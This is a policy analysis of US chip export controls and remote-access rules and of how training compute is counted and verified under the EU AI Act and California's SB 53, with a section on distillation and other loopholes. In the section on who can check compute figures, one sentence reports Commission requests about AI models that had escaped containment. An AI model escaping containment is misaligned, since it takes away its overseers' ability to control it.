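The October 2023 revision also prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers. The rule left unclear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing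 computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese developer that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore apparently rent one legally in Malaysia.

Estimates of how much computing Chinese firms rent vary. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing made up more than a third of China's supply, but its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model in November and put the share at about a fifth. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 24% for the end of 2026 and 31% for the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Rented chips matter more for advanced training than these shares suggest because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models,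 or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing performance).

About 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. This would have been roughly as much computing as Chinese firms already rented abroad, but BIS returned the applications without deciding on them.

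### Attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration tried to control chips in third countries with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a worldwide licensing system and capped how much computing power most countries could import. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but had no replacement ready.

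The replacement came 18 months later, in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million.

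That is the combined TPP of about 758 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, which is typical of a large training run, these chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover many data centres that only run models, as well as those that train them.

The rule also covers several ways around it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the 12 million threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that renting through an intermediary counts, and that exporters must treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning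 sign. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

All exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

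The largest gap is probably an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. The same chips can be used for recommender systems and language models, so a regulator would have to see what the chips were doing to know whether the exemption applied. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States.

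The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate remote access. A data-centre operator could reasonably cite both that support and BIS's earlier advice in court.

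Another bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds can be no more than 600 km away, which rules out mainland China. Location checks would help against smuggling but not remote access, because a company in Beijing could rent a chip in Johor that passes them.

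### How many chips are smuggled

The most careful estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025 (90% confidence). The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

Epoch started with indictments and investigative reporting, which contained evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The bottom of its range is roughly that figure, and the higher estimates add an allowance for undetected smuggling. The documented cases make up a little under half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest.

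According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. The difference of about $3.2 billion is consistent with smuggling, but countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

A company can be involved in both renting and smuggling. ChinaTalk reports that US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent data-centre space in Malaysia. Chinese developers had less reason to pay smugglers while renting seemed legal. Restrictions on renting will probably increase demand for smuggled chips, so the authorities need to enforce both sets of rules at once.

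### Whether the controls worked

The controls mostly failed in the case of the redesigned A800 and H800 chips. For about a year, Chinese companies could buy chips with the same processing performance as the ones the US government had restricted, and DeepSeek used them to train V3, a model that competed with American ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model.

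The opposing view is that a control succeeds if the compliant product is worse or if total supply falls. For the H20, success by this standard depends heavily on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. If all of them had been H20s, they would have matched about 150,000 H100s in combined processing performance but about 1.2 million in combined memory bandwidth. The October 2023 revision thus greatly reduced what Chinese companies could train with legal imports but did much less to limit how many people could use the finished models.

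Total supply also seems to be lower than it would have been without the controls. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted purchases, domestic production, smuggling and rentals, and estimated China's supply at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated that China's AI industry needed 2.8 million, although its author says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The November figures imply about six million, but ChinaTalk had changed its model in the meantime, so the difference does not measure growth.

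The controls are not the only reason for China's small share. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, researcher Kyle Chan blamed limited capital as well as export controls. He said Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But the applications for 1.12 million H200s suggest that the largest Chinese companies could afford advanced chips in far greater numbers than they were allowed to buy. Beijing's own policy also affects the 2026 figures. The Chinese government kept out the H200s stored in Hong Kong, which nearly match Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025.

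Critics of the controls also argue that they helped China build a rival chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chip production sped up as controls tightened, and that scarcity probably encouraged more efficient models. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. Still, a ban on the best foreign chips helps domestic manufacturers find customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the performance of Huawei's newest chip between that of the H100 and the H200.

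Huawei is limited more by how many chips it can make than by their quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's production is growing, but so far it has replaced only a small part of the compute that the controls cut off.

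Evidence on the models is harder to interpret. Chan said in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute, partly because Chinese developers can learn from existing models, including by distillation. Nobody knows how large the capability gap would have been without the controls, so its size alone can't show whether the controls worked.

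The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence, because it suddenly restricted a supply that Chinese developers were already using. ChinaTalk estimates that for each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks, China's frontier compute will be delayed by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The biggest uncertainty is how much the rule will block, which depends on enforcement, licensing decisions and smuggling.

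In December, The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* carried a Reuters report that the developer Z.ai was behind schedule on its next main model. Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule they dislike, as American banks did, and a delay only weeks after the rule took effect could have other causes. Spending plans are better evidence. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and three unnamed sources told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers would probably slow. If domestic chips had been as good and as easy to get, the companies would have had little reason to cut back.

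BIS took longer to respond to workarounds that were further from the original rule. It acted against the A800 after 11 months and the H20 after about 17, but it took just over three years to restrict remote access after the October 2023 revision had made renting the obvious alternative. BIS could make all these changes without new legislation, but California's Department of Technology would have to ask the Legislature to change a number in SB 53.

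## How training compute is counted and how precise the count is

A finished model contains no record of how many operations were used to train it, so the developer has to estimate the total. It can do this from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips it used, whose speed is listed on their data sheets, and how long it used them.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. Language models process text as tokens, each usually a short word or part of a longer one. For each training token, a typical model uses every weight in about six operations. To make a prediction (the forward pass), it multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights (the backward pass) takes about four more. This gives the formula:

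C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so P should include only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × P × D | Source of the inputs |
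|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's technical report, July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's technical report, December 2024 |

Meta's report gives the same total for Llama. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

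The formula leaves out some computation, mainly comparing each token with earlier ones in the same passage. For a model with the dimensions Meta published for Llama, this adds about 4% to the formula's figure for passages of 8,192 tokens and about two-thirds for passages of 131,072 tokens. Meta used very long passages only late in pre-training, so including this work hardly changes its total. The formula would substantially undercount the compute for a model trained mostly on long documents or long chains of reasoning.

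The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and Meta's technical report gives utilisation of 38 to 43%. Multiplying these gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 to 25% more than the other method gives. Part of the difference is probably time when the chips were reserved but not training, since Meta reported hundreds of interruptions.

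The hardware method is less reliable when utilisation has to be guessed. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s. An outsider who assumed the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak would estimate 3.8 × 10^24 operations, close to the table's figure. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and assuming 40% of that peak would give 7.6 × 10^24.

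### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission counts compute differently for each threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, which indicates a general-purpose model, it counts only operations that directly update the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

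| Counted towards 10^25 | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation |
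| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, can account for most of the total compute. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens and then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations and generating the data takes another 8 × 10^24, so the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over the threshold. If the developer published the data set, the operations used to generate it would apparently no longer count. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material.

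A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, argues that the compute spent generating synthetic data should not count, because it has no direct connection to what ends up in the final training mixture. The European Commission, by contrast, counts some discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws everything away, none of it counts. A developer with a lot of unused data therefore has some room to choose whether to describe it as rejected samples or a failed experiment.

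The developer must estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the total. Any further training of the model by the same developer counts toward that total, even after release, so a model can exceed the threshold long after its first run. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify it.

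### A model estimated at 9 × 10^24

The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 operations, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If every value in that range were equally likely, there would be a 31% chance that the model was over the threshold. The developer could report its best estimate, stay within the permitted error and still be wrong about whether the presumption of systemic risk applies.

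The same problem affects any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B is far enough above the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 far enough below it, that a 30% error would not change which side either model falls on.

The developer can narrow the range after training, when it knows exactly how many parameters and tokens it used. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from synthetic data and reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts and the developer may not have kept good records. The developer's estimate is probably too low, because unlike the seismologists who estimated nuclear yields, the developer chooses its own method and benefits from a low answer. A regulator could ask for the training logs, or avoid relying on the count by designating the model based on its capabilities.

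### California's shorter rule

The California Legislature gave much less detail. As in Europe, California's count includes the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Unlike the European count, it also includes operations on whole numbers.

SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, merged weights, evaluations or an acceptable margin of error. The statute says only what the count "shall include", so a court could add other things. If both stages in the synthetic-data example were ten times as large, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 with the generated data and 4.2 × 10^25 without it, and California's threshold lies between the two. It is also unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the original training run. The EU has a separate rule for that case.

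The Californian developer doesn't have to tell anyone its figure. Its transparency report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. A developer that concludes it used 9.9 × 10^25 operations can publish nothing. In Europe, a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations still needs technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, though some open-source models are exempt.

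### Who can check the figure

Legal thresholds for training compute depend on developers to report their own totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States under Executive Order 14110 set up an independent technical way to verify those totals.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models and fine their developers, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has begun to use its powers, but apparently not to check compute. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment.

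Researchers outside the company usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has or how many tokens it was trained on, so they have to estimate its training compute from reports about hardware. Suppose a company trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days, at 30 to 45% utilisation. The total could be anywhere from 4.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so outsiders couldn't tell whether SB 53 covered the model. In practice the number of chips would be uncertain too.

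Cloud providers could help count training compute, because they already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but each provider sees only its own customers, and developers with their own data centres don't appear in the records. The records also don't show how much of the chips' capacity was used, so on their own they give only an upper limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, assuming the chips ran at full speed gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is nearly three times the real total and enough to put the model over California's threshold. Software can help identify which jobs are AI training. In one set of tests, classifiers based on power use, network traffic and chip activity were right 95% of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work.

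A meter inside the chip would be the most direct check. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against anyone determined to cheat. One alternative puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another encloses the chip with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. Even if work had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, most chips would not have meters until sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

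Even a perfect meter would give a different total from the one the law requires. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. This adds at most a second forward pass, which raises the number of operations by about a third. The meter would include these repeated operations, which the European count excludes. Someone would also have to separate the operations used for training from those used for evaluations and failed experiments on the same chips.

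### How many models will cross fixed lines

Fixed thresholds cover more models every year as developers use more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of covered models will grow. They assumed that the world's AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers spend 30 to 40% of it on training models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when a few very large models used most of the training compute.

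| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These counts include some models that neither European nor American rules would cover, such as those that will be available only in China. They also leave out many less prominent models, because Kumar and Manning relied on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

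If the counts grew at a steady percentage rate from April 2025 to the 2028 medians, about 65 models would be above 10^25 and 11 above 10^26 at the end of 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, which is less precise but consistent with this estimate. The same growth would put about 30 models above 10^26 at the end of 2027, close to the Epoch AI projection that Maldonado cited. This agreement is not very strong support, since both forecasts come from Epoch's data.

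The number of models above the threshold matters because the Commission has to supervise them. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects hundreds to pass 10^25 in the next few years and says it is unclear how the Commission will cope, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*). He wants the EU to re-examine the threshold.

The Commission can raise the threshold but doesn't appear to have done so by late November 2026. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of reporting on an internal Commission note. But in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. The EU's July amendments to the AI Act didn't change the timetable for general-purpose models' duties, according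 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2025 counting guidelines also seem to be unchanged.

### A line that moves with the largest model

A regulator could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, instead of setting a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for that number much more easily than for the rising number a fixed threshold would capture.

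A relative threshold could stop covering a developer's model even though the model was no safer. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a developer planning a run of 6 × 10^25 would be covered. If a competitor then trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the developer would no longer be covered. The threshold would also be only as precise as the estimate of the largest run, so if outsiders knew that total only to within a factor of three, they would know the threshold no more precisely. A regulator would need the leading developer to disclose its total, at least confidentially, before other developers could know whether they were covered.

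The EU already has a relative test, because a developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by comparing its model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects the most advanced models to improve over time, so the presumption should become easier to rebut each year for a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. This makes the fixed threshold less strict for models above it, but the developer must present the argument and comply with the duties in the meantime.

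### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

The main arguments over compute as a proxy date from two 2024 papers. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a GovAI paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute as a first filter, partly because outsiders can check it. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to a notification and closer tests, so a false alarm imposes a fairly small burden.

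In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that fixed thresholds were likely to miss risky models because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models kept overtaking larger, older ones, and some techniques improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute. She recommended thresholds that move over time and are combined with other measures.

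A compute threshold can work as a first filter if closer tests can clear the harmless models above it, but nobody applies those tests to dangerous models below it. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore depends on there being few such dangerous models, while Hooker's evidence suggests that their number will grow.

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest evidence since then for Hooker's argument. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, five months after Llama's release and with less than a tenth of the training compute. The EU presumes systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3. Such a large difference in compute is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed compute threshold separates models by capability, although benchmarks don't measure danger and a company's tests of its own model deserve some caution.

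Policy has mostly followed Heim and Koessler. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission called compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, and said it would keep looking for others. California, New York and Illinois based their definitions of a frontier model on compute. But Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures, which regulators have been slow to do. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Those rules could help it catch models that the compute threshold misses.

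Their claim that outsiders can check the figure has also held up less well than the rest of the argument. Outsiders could in principle check a developer's total against cloud records and training logs, but neither the EU nor California routinely requires an independent check.

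## Technical studies of capability gained outside the training count

Even an accurate count of training compute would miss some of what makes a model capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get more capability from fewer counted operations. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use one model to help train another, expand a small model into a larger one, or spend more compute each time the model answers a question.

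These studies were written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, before SB 53 or the European Commission's counting guidelines existed. Those later texts closed some of the gaps, so the table compares the studies' estimates with the current rules.

| Route | Counted towards the EU line? | Counted under SB 53? | Estimate by Pistillo and Villalobos | Their repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if the same developer does it | Yes, if the same developer does it | Adds general capability above about 15% of the original compute | Count it once it passes 15% |
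| Reuse, including distillation | Generating private data counts, training the larger model does not | Not mentioned | Saves up to about 90% of training compute | Cover the new model if the old one was covered, or lower the line tenfold |
| Expansion | Yes, both stages | Probably both stages | Saves 20 to 76% | Lower the line to between a half and a fifth |
| Inference | No | No | Saves about 99% in return for 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

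### Fine-tuning and expansion

A developer could train a model to just below the compute threshold and then fine-tune it. The executive order left it unclear whether the fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts it because its total is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

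Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted less than California does. Most fine-tuning uses under 1% of the original compute and mainly sharpens abilities that the model already has. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, far too many for a regulator to follow. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model more capable in general. They used a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. In the version they chose, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Results vary by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% fall in error:

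0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer needs about 14.4% more compute to get that improvement, which they rounded up to 15%.

Their rule would itself create a small gap. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 14% would have used 1.03 × 10^26 in total, but none of the fine-tuning would count. The calculation also assumes that a fine-tuning operation improves a model about as much as a pre-training one. Pistillo and Villalobos mention an exception, a training method that greatly improved a model's results using 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. California's simpler rule looks better on both points, at least for a developer working on its own model.

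Expansion starts with a small trained model, adds untrained weights and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. In one set of experiments, expanded models reached the same performance as ordinary ones with about half the compute, and training the small starting model took only 1% of the total. The highest saving cited, 76%, comes from an image model, and the language models in these studies were tiny by current standards. Nobody has publicly shown that the savings are as large at 10^25 operations.

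The EU counts the training of any weights a developer starts from, so splitting the training into two stages does not lower the count there. Expanding a model may still reduce the total number of operations. Pistillo and Villalobos propose correcting for this with a lower threshold for expanded models, of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. It is hard to see why expansion should get its own threshold when dozens of other efficiency improvements would not.

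### Modifying another company's model

The European count adds up compute only within one developer's work. When a different company modifies a general-purpose model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 1.27 × 10^25. Another company could continue the training with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for nearly 5 trillion more tokens. That is more than three times the compute DeepSeek used for all of V3, and it would put a new model trained from scratch above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But because the company would be modifying Llama with just under a third of its original training compute, it would normally have none of a provider's duties.

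Above the one-third threshold, the modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the risks that such a large modification adds. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking.

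It is less clear whether a smaller modification can ever count. In the guidelines, the one-third threshold is only an indication of a "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes that underlying test as case by case. But under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. A company just below the threshold would cite the FAQ and the Commission would cite the guidelines, but neither document binds a court.

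Many modifiers don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if they can't estimate it either, their threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. For an original trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, this would lower the threshold from 1.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to estimate the original's training compute, and to prefer a high estimate.

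The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a series of modifications by different companies. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the total would more than double without any of them adding more than a third. Pistillo and Villalobos apply their 15% test to all modifications taken together, which would catch this, but someone would have to record each model's earlier modifications.

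### Learning from a larger model

Distillation, from a "teacher" model to a "student", is the best-known form of reuse. Pistillo and Villalobos also include two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained system demonstrates a task to a new one, which can then surpass it. One kickstarted system matched a system trained from scratch in about a tenth of the training steps. Reincarnation reuses earlier systems more generally. It reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the old system, but only by a factor of two to five when the aim was to beat it.

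They conclude from these results that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, which is a generous reading. Several of their examples compare the sizes of the student and the teacher, and a student a tenth as large is usually somewhat worse. Their most direct comparison, between distilled and ordinary models with equal performance, shows a 60% saving, or a factor of 2.5. The researchers in that experiment also had full access to the teacher, whereas a company using a commercial service sees little more than the text it returns.

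DeepSeek published stronger evidence in January 2025. It fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. In DeepSeek's tests, the fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of problems in a hard mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuning used very little compute. Alibaba trained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. Even if DeepSeek's examples averaged 10,000 tokens and it went through them three times, the fine-tuning took about 5 × 10^21 operations. That is roughly 0.13% of the original compute, and about 250 times less than the one-third rule requires to make DeepSeek the provider. A test based on the amount of compute can't detect this kind of change, because the change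 depended on the quality of the examples.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes. A legislature could cover any student model whose teacher was above the compute threshold, or it could divide the threshold by ten for reused models. The teacher rule fits the problem better, but it would cover small models that run on a phone and require regulators to know which model was the teacher. Dividing by ten would lower the threshold to 10^24 operations in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. DeepSeek's student model would still have fallen below the US threshold, but it would have exceeded the European one if its original training counted.

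They also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. California partly covers this case, since training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, but the student needs no transparency report. In Europe, coverage depends on whether the teacher counts as placed on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does if the company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Producing training data for a commercial model could arguably meet that description, but the guidelines don't mention this case.

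### Distillation across borders

In distillation, the teacher and student models can belong to rival companies in different countries. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and in February 2026 it alleged in a memo to a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still doing so. The same month, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

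These are allegations by competitors, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind them. The American companies also benefit commercially from the argument that Chinese models are copies. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had not intentionally put other models' outputs into V3's pre-training data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If that is right, a developer can train on a foreign model's outputs unintentionally, which would make a rule based on the teacher model's identity difficult to apply fairly.

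Counting the operations used to generate the data would not help much either. Suppose the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens and the teacher used 200 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, the total is 3.2 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.3% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The student's developer couldn't calculate this total accurately, because it doesn't know the size of a closed model.

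Export controls on chips don't cover this transfer, because the student model's developer needs only access to the teacher model's answers. The main obstacle is the teacher's owner, which can check its customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. Owners already have a commercial reason to do this, since it protects their own models, but they don't have to tell a regulator which foreign models may have gained the capability.

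### How inference replaces training

Extra inference can improve answers mainly by letting a model write out a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one correct answer. The correct answer still has to be recognised, so repeated attempts work well for computer code that can be run and for mathematics with checkable answers.

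Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, so if *k* is the multiple of normal inference:

equivalent training compute ≈ actual training compute × *k*^0.7

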